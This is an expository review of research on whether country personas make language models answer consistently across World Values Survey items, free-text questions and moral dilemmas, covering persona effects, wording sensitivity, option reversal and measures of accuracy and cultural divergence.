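# Do Country Personas Make Language Models Behave Consistently Across Surveys, Free Text and Moral Dilemmas?

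## Country personas and the four kinds of task used to test them

A country persona is an instruction to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a person from a particular country. It can be a single sentence before the question, such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand." Some researchers add an age, sex or level of schooling, and some have a model write a short biography first.

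Two other instructions resemble a country persona but have different purposes. A user who writes "I am from Thailand" describes themselves without saying who the model should answer as. A user who asks how someone from Thailand would answer wants a forecast. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on the same four models and found that they shifted the answers by different amounts, so it matters which one a study used.

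Researchers use personas to simulate opinion surveys and focus groups. Ordinary users may want them too. For example, someone in Amman who must write to colleagues in English may not want the letter to express American values. Personas are useful in both cases because, without one, language models tend to answer questions about values like people in rich, secular, Western countries. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) collects much of the evidence, including work on American policy questions in which models' answers resembled those of younger, college-educated liberals.

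Nobody has established the cause. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, suggest English prompts, unbalanced training text and the values of developers based in the United States. A later result makes the developers' nationality seem a weak explanation by itself. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from the three countries, and none of the models did best on its home population. The worst result for any model on any country was the Chinese model's, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese personas. It was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may partly explain its poor result.

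### The survey and the map

In this research, the human answers used for comparison usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS). Since 1981, social scientists have used it to ask representative national samples a common set of questions about religion, family, politics and work, in seven waves and more than 90 countries. The questions are multiple-choice, so a researcher can easily paste one into a prompt and compare the model's answer with the national one.

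Ten of its questions have a special standing. They ask about

- happiness,
- trust in other people,
- respect for authority,
- signing petitions,
- the importance of God,
- whether homosexuality is justifiable,
- whether abortion is justifiable,
- national pride,
- the goals a country should pursue,
- the qualities children should learn at home.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these ten to map the world's cultures. The map's vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religious doctrine is in a society. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), a society's position on the horizontal axis indicates how far individuals can plan their lives without obligations to kin.

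Researchers reduce the ten answers to two coordinates using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the answers that preserve as much of their variation as possible. A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates. The two axes capture 39% of the variation among individual respondents, so the map leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. Because many different sets of answers produce the same point, a model can be very close to a country on the map while getting several of that country's answers wrong.

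### What naming a country did to GPT's answers

Tao and colleagues made country personas a standard technique with a study posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. They used the map as their measure. Their human data came from the WVS merged with its European sister survey, which together had 393,536 sets of answers collected in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. Five places lacked usable answers to at least one of the ten questions, which left 107.

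The team tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each model answered the ten questions first as "an average human being" with no nationality, then as one born and living in each of the 107 places. The team set the models' randomness to zero. To reduce the effect of wording sensitivity (answers that change when the phrasing changes but the meaning does not), they averaged the answers over ten versions of the instruction, with "typical person" or "individual" in place of "average human being". The team tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI withdrew it too soon. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model's point and the country's point.

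| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country persona | Places where the persona brought the model closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The persona helped on average for every model, but it failed to help in 20% to 30% of places. The remaining distance of 1.57 was still about as large as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

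The averages hide some odd cases. With GPT-4o, adding a persona cut Jordan's distance from its target from 4.10 to 0.36 but raised Finland's from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o without a persona already answered almost exactly like Finland, so telling it to be Finnish should have changed almost nothing. Instead, its answers moved by at least 2.23, the difference between the two distances. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland show the same pattern. GPT-4o may have moved away from its default whenever a nationality was named, even if the default was already right, but distances alone can't show whether this is so. The failures were not confined to countries close to the default, since Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

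These figures are dated, since the newest of the five models is from May 2024, but the broad pattern also appears in other models. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with a shorter persona, "You are a citizen of X." Without a persona, the models again clustered toward the self-expression side of the map, and the persona reduced the mean distance for all five. Llama 3.3 ended up closest, going from 2.22 to 0.97, while Llama 4 improved least, from 2.82 to 2.01.

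### Four kinds of task

All of this concerns ten survey questions with fixed answers. People's WVS answers correlate with some of what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a language model, and they leave open how a persona affects longer writing. Eren and colleagues add that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily mean culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or in decisions. Testing this requires other tasks, and researchers have used four kinds.

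**Multiple-choice surveys.** The model picks one of the options given, a format known as forced choice. Its answers are easy to score and can be compared with existing answers from people in the persona's country.

In **free-text tasks**, the model writes advice, an essay or an explanation in its own words. A person or a second model then codes the text's stance. This coding is a new source of error, and the text may express no stance, which a forced choice does not allow.

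**Moral dilemmas.** The model reads about a situation where every available action sacrifices something morally important, and judges what someone should do. If a dilemma sets loyalty against fairness, the model has to choose between them, whereas respondents to a moral questionnaire rate how well each statement describes them and can rate both equally high. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, had personas answer a 36-item questionnaire of this kind as well as the ten map questions.

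**Chosen actions.** The model acts, or appears to act, by accepting an offer in a negotiation, spending a budget or calling a software tool. Some of these tasks have many steps, and each step affects the next. Researchers use the term "value-action gap" when these actions conflict with the model's stated values.

The boundaries between these kinds of task are not sharp. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models judged how severe a friend's depression was and whether to recommend a therapist. This is much closer to everyday use than a question about national pride, even though the model only has to supply a rating. Cultural personas seemed to shift the judgements, but the effect may depend on the model.

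### Persona effect and transfer

Comparing tasks requires a common scale. Take one value, say the weight a respondent gives to religion, and score every answer from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the task allows). Write s(T, c) for the model's average score in task T with the persona for country c, and s(T, none) for its score on the same items without a persona. The persona effect is the difference:

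E(T, c) = s(T, c) − s(T, none)

Transfer from task T to task U means that the two effects point the same way:

E(T, c) × E(U, c) > 0

Both effects should also be larger than the variation from asking the same question again. Otherwise, two random changes in the same direction would count as transfer. A persona is consistent across a set of tasks when its effect transfers between all of them.

Requiring only the same direction in both tasks is a modest test. A stricter test could require similar sizes, E(T, c) ≈ E(U, c), or require the personas of several countries to rank in the same order in both tasks.

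An invented example shows how these come apart. A model receives personas for three imaginary countries, A, B and C, and three tasks that all bear on religion:

- The survey item is "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10.
- The request for advice comes from someone whose new job would mean working on the weekly day of worship. A coder rates the reply from 1 (religion plays no part) to 5 (religion decides the matter).
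- In the dilemma, a shopkeeper has promised to open for a supplier who badly needs the income, and the date turns out to be a holy day. The score is the share of 100 runs in which the model keeps the holy day and breaks the promise.

Without a persona, the model answers 4 on the survey item, its advice is rated 2, and it keeps the holy day in 30 runs. These results rescale to 0.33, 0.25 and 0.30. When given the persona of a person from A, it answers 10 on the survey item, which rescales to 1.00, so the persona effect is +0.67. The table shows the other results, with persona effects in brackets.

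| Invented scores, 0 to 1 | No persona | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.33 | 1.00 (+0.67) | 0.67 (+0.33) | 0.44 (+0.11) |
| Advice on the job | 0.25 | 0.35 (+0.10) | 0.45 (+0.20) | 0.30 (+0.05) |
| Holy-day dilemma | 0.30 | 0.25 (−0.05) | 0.20 (−0.10) | 0.10 (−0.20) |

Each of the three country personas shifts the model's answers in the same direction in the advice as in the survey, but the size and ranking of the shifts change. Country A's shrinks from 0.67 to 0.10, and B overtakes A. Between the survey and the dilemma, the ranking stays the same, with A above B above C, but the direction changes. In the dilemma, every persona makes the model less likely to put religion first than it was with no persona. Whether the model looks consistent or contradictory across the survey and the dilemma therefore depends on whether a study reports only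 rankings or only directions.

The reason is that the direction of a persona effect depends on the baseline score, s(T, none), which does not affect a ranking of personas against one another. When the baseline is the bare question, the persona effect includes the effect of role-playing a human being as well as that of the country. If the instruction to play a human being makes a model more careful about promises, for example, all three dilemma scores fall, whatever the country. Tao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using "an average human being" as their baseline, so that the persona added a nationality and little else.

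Requiring effects to be the same size is the strictest test, because effects that match in size for every country also match in direction and ranking. It is also the least reliable in practice. Nobody knows how many points on a ten-point scale should correspond to one more holy day kept in a hundred, and the result depends on how the measures are rescaled.

### Consistent and wrong

None of these tests involves real people from the country. Suppose that people in country B, when interviewed, average 3 on the importance of God. The persona moved the model's answer from 4 to 7, further from that average, and then pushed its advice in the same direction. The persona's effect would have transferred from the survey to the advice, but it would have been in the wrong direction both times.

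Accuracy therefore needs its own measure. Wedgwood and colleagues use one that keeps the two questions apart. Let B be the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer with the country instruction, H the distribution of human answers in that country, and d a distance between 0 and 1. Then

shift = d(R, B)

gain in accuracy = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The gain in accuracy can't exceed the shift, but it can be much smaller, or negative. Across 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of language and country, a persona shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.193 on average and brought them 0.031 closer to the human ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 0.192 and 0.019. Translation caused some of this shift, since many of the prompts were in other languages and translation alone shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137. One answer can't perfectly match a population whose members disagree, but even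 allowing for that, most of the shift did not make the answers more accurate.

A model can give highly repeatable answers and still not match the published differences between countries. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They gave it Saudi and American personas and a 24-item questionnaire built on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, and sent every prompt 30 times. The answers hardly varied, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 means that repeated answers agree perfectly. In English, the gap between the two personas covered 87% of the gap in Hofstede's published scores, measured along the direction of the published gap. But the personas also differed in other directions, and the overall discrepancy between the two gaps was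 62% of the published gap's size.

Most of the deviation came from the long-term orientation dimension. Hofstede's scores put Saudi Arabia 10 points above the United States, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones. Hofstede's scores are a rough guide, drawn from different respondents in different periods, so a discrepancy of a few points would mean little, but a reversal this large is harder to dismiss. It appeared in both Arabic and English, and repeating the same question thirty more times would not have exposed it.

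## Multiple-choice surveys: what a country persona changes and how much wording matters

There are several ways to bring a country into a prompt, and on recent models a persona is not the most accurate. In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues compared a persona ("Answer as if you are from Kenya") with a statement about the user ("I am from Kenya"), a request for a forecast ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"), and the question alone in the country's main survey language. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the question alone in English. A negative figure means the answers moved further from those of people in the country.

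| Model | Question in local language only | User from the country | Country persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone improved accuracy only for Gemini. Saying where the user came from helped three of the models slightly and made Qwen a little less accurate. The persona helped all four models, but the forecast did at least as well on each and gained more than twice as much on GPT-5.4. Gemini's figures are harder to compare because it answered 86% of the questions as a persona and only 79% as a forecaster.

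Most of the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the human ones remained even with the forecast. The plain answers were 0.34 away on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona reduced this distance by about 9% and the forecast by about 21%. These percentages understate the improvement because no single answer can match a divided population. If half of a country picks 1 and the other half picks 4 on a four-point scale, every possible answer is 0.5 away on average.

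A persona that fails to match its country doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of that country. The persona and forecast prompts for Kenya call on the same knowledge, yet GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more accurate as forecasters in all 13 combinations of language and country, Qwen in 11 and Claude in 7. The persona may have been hurt by the instruction at the end of its prompt to choose the option closest to the model's own view if unsure, since it's unclear whose view that is when a model is playing a Kenyan. But the forecast prompt ended with the same instruction, which suits a forecast even less.

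The forecast prompt helped most for countries whose values differ most from the models' defaults. Jordan gained most on GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, while the prompt helped little on any model for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were less accurate than its plain English answers. Tao and colleagues found a similar result for Finland, where GPT-4o's answers needed almost no correction but the persona moved them anyway.

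The effect of naming a country also varied by topic. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall, and this topic was the clearest success for the other models as well. Forecasts of trust in institutions were poor. GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report, and it predicted far more trust in India than Indian respondents report. A researcher who tested transfer on religion would learn little about trust in courts or the police, even if the test succeeded. Religion is still a tempting choice because naming a country improves those answers most reliably.

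Training a model for speakers of a language did not guarantee better results. Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. With a Russian persona, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B gained 0.020, slightly more than GPT-5.4 (0.012) and Qwen (0.006). Jais-2-8B gained almost nothing from personas for three Arabic-speaking countries (0.004). Its forecasts for those countries were less accurate than its plain answers, while all four large models' forecasts were more accurate than their plain answers. The difference in size could explain this as easily as the difference in training data.

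### Adding detail to the persona

Naming a country has little effect, but a fuller description might have more. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes personas built from answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. These personas improved predictions of survey answers, on average, in every country tested. The researchers then measured each question's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the contribution over different combinations of the other questions. The question about a country's goals improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

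Demographic personas worked less well. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) described real American WVS respondents to a model by up to eight characteristics, including age, income, religion and ethnic group. They compared the model's answers to 31 questions with each person's own answers, and with the answers the model gave without any description. Across more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, the descriptions did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Most questions were hardly affected, and the decline was concentrated in a few questions and in small subgroups. The models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small, and a larger one might use the descriptions better. Still, someone's view of abortion probably reveals more about their other values than their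 income does, which would explain why the value personas helped and the demographic ones did not.

### National differences that grow or shrink

A model can be fairly accurate on each country separately and still get the differences between countries wrong. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured those differences directly. For each question they took the distribution of answers in every country and the average of all those distributions. They then computed how far each country lies from the average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Averaging over questions and countries gives a single number, D. Their score compares simulated respondents with real ones:

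preservation = D(simulated) / D(human)

A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Chae and colleagues call scores above 100% caricature and scores below it flattening.

They simulated 300 respondents per country with Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B. The simulated respondents answered six WVS items for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three. Tao and colleagues' one-sentence persona produced scores from 184% to 501%. Long profiles listing about thirty attributes, such as occupation, religion and exercise habits, produced scores from 14% to 59%. Brief character sketches fell between the two, at 44% to 99%.

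These percentages overstate the distortion, because the score grows roughly with the square of a country's distance from the average. When the researchers moved every country in the human data to 1.5 times its distance from the average, the score rose to 254% on the WVS items and 231% on the personality test. By that comparison, the short persona made national differences about 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as in the human data, and the long profiles shrank them to about 40% to 80% of their original size.

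Some of the caricature arises because simulated respondents from the same country disagree too little. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same sentence, so their answers could differ only by chance. Suppose 60% of real respondents in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. If the model makes everyone in the first country agree and everyone in the second disagree, the direction of the difference is right, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

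A simpler explanation for the flattening is that Chae and colleagues drew the attributes in the long profiles from the same list for every country, so a simulated Indian's religion came from the same pool as a simulated German's. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. Even so, the long profiles usually came closest to the human answers by the standard measures of distance. This is possible because the differences between real countries are small compared with the models' errors. Using the six-country average of the WVS answers as the prediction for every country would give an error only 9% as large as the models' typical error. A method can therefore do well on accuracy while giving nearly the same answers for every country.

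The preservation score is also limited, because it ignores direction. Two countries could swap places and the score would stay the same, so it would not show a reversal like the one between JEV's Saudi and American personas on long-term orientation.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, also reported flattening, this time on moral questions, but his own figures only partly support him. He gave six open-weight models personas from 19 countries and had each persona answer a 36-item moral questionnaire 50 times. For each item, he tested whether answers differed between personas by more than the variation within each persona would predict. He writes that most of these tests found no significant difference. That is true of Mistral 7B, whose personas differed on only 2 of the 35 items he could test. His table of results shows the opposite for the other five:

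| Model | Items on which personas differed significantly | Items he could test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 35 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33 | 36 |

These counts show that the personas make a difference, but the personas may still differ less than real countries do, because with 950 answers per item even a small difference can be significant. Münker's plot of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that they do differ less for that model, since the countries lie closer together than in the human data. His measure of accuracy is harder to use. He describes it as a mean absolute difference between human and model answers, but it reaches 4.79, and two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 apart.

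### Reversing the options

Wedgwood and colleagues report 21,008 answers, exactly one for each combination of four models, four instructions, 13 language-country pairs and 101 questions. Because they asked each question only once per combination, we can't tell from their results whether an answer would survive a trivial change to the question.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested such changes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions with four ordered options from the WVS and from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. None of the models had a persona in this test.

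One change reversed the list of options. In the question about how important religion is, for example, "Very important" was option 1 in one version and option 4 in the other. The second change was whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its full text. Khan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the averages for each pair of versions.

The yardstick for these shifts was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is worth a third of a point, so a model reaches 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about 34% of the questions. The shifts often exceeded this, so changing the layout could shift these models' answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

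Persona effects may still be reliable despite this, because a change of layout may move the answers with and without the persona equally. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on the importance of religion without a persona and 0.70 with one, and the scores become 0.55 and 0.85 when the options are reversed. Both answers move by 0.15, more than the yardstick, but the persona effect stays at 0.30. If the reversed scores were 0.55 and 0.60 instead, the effect would fall to 0.05. Distinguishing these cases requires reversing the options both with and without the persona.

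### The distance between a persona and its country

Khan and colleagues did use personas in another experiment with the same models and questions. The prompt told the model to imagine being a person from one of the 15 countries and to convince readers that the answer came from a typical person there. The instruction to convince readers may invite stereotypes, since a stereotyped answer is the easiest to recognise as typical.

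They represented each country by a list of its 180 average answers and each persona by a list of the model's 180 answers, and measured the straight-line distance between lists. They then compared two averages:

ratio = mean distance between models and countries / mean distance between countries

A ratio below 1 would mean that the personas were closer to the countries than the countries were to one another. The ratio was 6.14, and even the best of the five models had a ratio of 5.66. Khan and colleagues concluded that people from one country are a better stand-in for people from another than a language model is, whatever persona it has.

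The comparison is uneven because a country's average can take any value on the scale, while a single answer has to be one of four. If a country's respondents split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% across the options, their average is 0.5, and the nearest options are 0.17 away. A model that always chose the nearest option would still do well overall, with a ratio of about 0.8 if national averages are spread evenly between the options and two countries typically differ by 0.114 on a question.

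A real citizen would do much worse. In the same example, individual respondents' answers typically differ from their own country's average by 0.34 (the standard deviation), so a respondent, or a model that imitated one perfectly, would score about 3 on this test and appear to fail.

This unevenness inflates the ratio, but not enough to explain 6.14. With the same 0.114, a ratio of 6.14 means that the model was typically wrong by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. To be that far off, it would have to pick the extreme option furthest from the national average on nearly every question. Either the countries in this calculation were closer together than 0.114 suggests, or something else, such as an error in lining up the scales, widened the gap between the model's answers and the national averages. Khan and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell which, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

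Khan and colleagues also used a program called DSPy to search for better instructions and worked examples for the prompt. They gave it human answers to half of the questions and tested the resulting prompt on the other half. The ratio fell to 1.94, which removed roughly two-thirds of the distance. They count this as another failure because the ratio is still above 1, but it is lower than a real citizen would score in the example. Most of the original failure seems to have come from the prompt rather than the models. However, the improved prompt may not have made the personas more Nigerian or more Japanese. The examples of human answers could have led the models to do something simpler, such as avoid the ends of the scale.

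### One answer or many

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how much relying on single answers matters. He put 143 WVS questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without personas. He first had the models always produce the most probable next word, which gives one fixed answer. He then had them choose words partly at random, ran the questionnaire many times and averaged the results. He also compared asking for a number straight away with asking for a step-by-step justification first. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' answers in English and the American average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

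| Model | Number only, single answer | Number only, many samples | Justification first, single answer | Justification first, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral justified its answers and gave only one per question, it was much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. When Libovický averaged many such answers from the same model to the same questions, the distance fell to about that between two Western countries. Averaging reduced the distance in every comparison in the table, partly because an average can fall between the answer options, as a national average does.

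Asking models to justify their answers first had no such regular effect. When Libovický averaged many samples, justification helped three models but doubled EuroLLM's distance from the Americans. With single answers, it more than doubled Qwen's distance. Libovický recommends combining justifications with at least 100 samples, but EuroLLM's result is a reason to check that advice on each new model. Many persona studies, including those by Tao and colleagues and by Wedgwood and colleagues, ask for only an answer, so their results may not hold when a model reasons before it replies.

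### Whether the answers fit together

Libovický also examined how answers to different questions correlate, which averages don't show. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He computed the correlation between every pair of questions, once across American respondents and once across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations.

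Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure, and the models differed from human populations by 1.1 to 2.1. The version of Mistral that matched the American averages best, at 0.022, was 1.62 away from the American correlations. Its correlations were also stronger than those among real respondents, so one of its answers could be used to predict the rest more accurately than a person's could.

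A model that is too consistent within a survey could mislead a study of whether a persona's behavior transfers between tasks. Each of Libovický's runs was one long conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and stick to them. If a researcher gives a persona a survey and then a dilemma in the same conversation, the model may match its dilemma response to the survey answers it can see. Using separate conversations prevents this because the model can't see its earlier answers.

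### Tone, chance and the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, similarly tested the Inglehart–Welzel map by putting its ten questions to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked each model to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person" and so on, without naming a country. They used ten phrasings and three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).

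Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. In Tao and colleagues' study, a country persona brought GPT-4o closer to its targets by 0.85 units on average. They averaged over ten phrasings, all neutral in tone, so the averaging could not have removed an effect of tone. But changing the tone tests more than sensitivity to wording, because the combative prompts were direct and decisive, and a respondent who takes that as an instruction might reasonably choose more extreme answers.

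To separate the sources of variation, Nguyen and Ahmad computed three standard deviations for each question. The first, σ(seed), describes how much a model's answer varies over ten repeats of the same prompt. The second, σ(prompt), describes how much it varies over the 30 combinations of phrasing and tone. The third, σ(culture), is the spread between the average answers of the different models. They combined the three into a noise-to-signal ratio:

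NSR = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

If the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answer is larger than the spread between models, and a single run can't reliably show whether that model differs from the others. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question. The test is strict because it adds the two kinds of noise, whereas independent errors are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the two kinds of noise are 0.8 and 0.6 and the spread between models is 1.2, adding the noise gives a ratio of 1.17, while the usual method gives 0.83.

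The name σ(culture) is also misleading for anyone interested in country personas, because the quantity measures differences between models. A persona study would need to measure how much one model's answers vary across country personas. If a model rates the importance of God at 10 as an Egyptian and at 3 as a Swede, wording noise of one or two points does little harm, even if the twelve models' own answers differ by less than the noise.

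Reliability did not increase with model size or price. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on only one, yet its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. The changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. When models differ widely from one another, a model can therefore have a low ratio even though its answer changes with the wording.

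Some models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. AceGPT also refused the question "How important is God", so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. When they restored the original wording, the typical noise-to-signal ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

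### Allowing "no preference"

A forced choice can also create a preference that disappears when the format allows another answer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, after making it choose between outcomes such as saving people in one country or another. Khan and colleagues suspected that this happened because the model had no neutral option. Using the same 11 countries, they had GPT-4o compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another. They tested every pair of countries in both orders, three times over.

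GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that ran from strongly preferring the first option to strongly preferring the second. When a fifth point labelled "No preference" was added in the middle, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons, and every country received the same score.

The ranking may still be meaningful. Developers train models to treat nationalities equally, and this training may produce the reply "no preference" even if a slight leaning remains. The forced choice would then reveal that leaning, while the five-point scale would show how GPT-4o behaves when it can stay neutral. This complicates comparisons between forced-choice surveys and free text, because most writing tasks also let a model stay neutral. An effect found only in a forced choice might vanish in writing even if the persona worked identically in both.

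GPT-4o had no persona in this experiment, and a persona may well make it less likely to choose a neutral answer. For example, we would expect a model playing a devout grandmother to have a preference about religion. An easy test would compare how often the model chooses the middle option with and without a country persona. The result would show how much of a persona effect on a four-point scale depends on the scale.

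### What a survey effect must survive

Before testing whether a persona effect carries over to another task, a researcher needs to know that the effect is stable across wordings. Checking the answers alone is not enough, so the researcher should compute the effect separately for each wording, from many samples. The effect should have the same sign for nearly all wordings, and its average across wordings should be clearly larger than its spread.

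Take two invented personas and five wordings of a question about religion:

| Persona effect | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First persona | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| Second persona | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 0.30 |

A study that reported only averages would not distinguish the two personas. Suppose that each produces an effect of −0.05 in written advice. This is a real failure to transfer for the first persona. The second persona's effect agrees with its results under two of the five survey wordings, so the two tasks disagree no more than the survey wordings disagree with each other.

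The wordings should include both orders of the options and at least one version with a neutral choice. A model may also refuse a question without a persona but answer it with one. There is then no baseline to subtract, and using the middle of the scale instead would invent one.

To rule out that role-play alone shifts the answer, the researcher should also check that personas for very different countries, such as Jordan and Finland, shift it by different amounts.

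None of these studies varied the persona, the phrasing and the order of the options together on the same questions while also taking repeated samples. Such an experiment would need only 32,000 short answers per model, using ten questions, fifteen countries and a baseline, ten phrasings, two orders and ten samples of each combination.

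## The same questions answered in free text

People rarely give a language model numbered options when they ask it for help. A country persona that only changed which number the model picked would be of little use to someone who wants a letter or some advice. The simplest way to check whether the persona does more than that is to ask the survey's questions without the options and see what stance the model takes in its own words.

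Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) established this method of comparison in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, though without personas. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model choose.

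In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues showed the statements and options to ten models without requiring them to choose. A version of Mistral 7B picked an option most often, for 76% of the statements. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never picked one. Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the answers that contained no valid choice. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Most contained arguments for both sides (63) or for one side (22).

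Some models picked an option when the prompt required a choice. GPT-3.5 did so for over 80% of the statements, but GPT-4 almost never did, even when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job. The models' positions changed again when they answered in free text.

A country persona may make a model more likely to take a side, so we can't infer from these results how a model with a persona behaves in free text.

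### Four versions of each question

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) ran the comparison with country personas. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, with higher education and an upper-middle-class background. Only the city and country changed.

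The questions were the ten behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24. Each came in four formats, shown here for abortion:

- **Original options:** rate how justifiable abortion is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).
- **Reversed options:** the same, but 1 means always and 10 means never.
- **Free text with a stance demanded:** give an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable", with the instruction to take a clear stance.
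- **Free text without a demand:** the same statement, with the words "Feel free to express yourself."

GPT-4o then read the free texts and assigned each one the survey option that fitted it best.

For the map questions, Kabir and colleagues compared each answer with the country's survey answer and computed two scores. The hard score is the share of exact matches:

H = exact matches / number of questions

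The soft score gives partial credit for near misses. If m is the model's answer, h the country's and q the number of options, then the credit on a question with ordered options is

credit = 1 − |m − h| / (q − 1)

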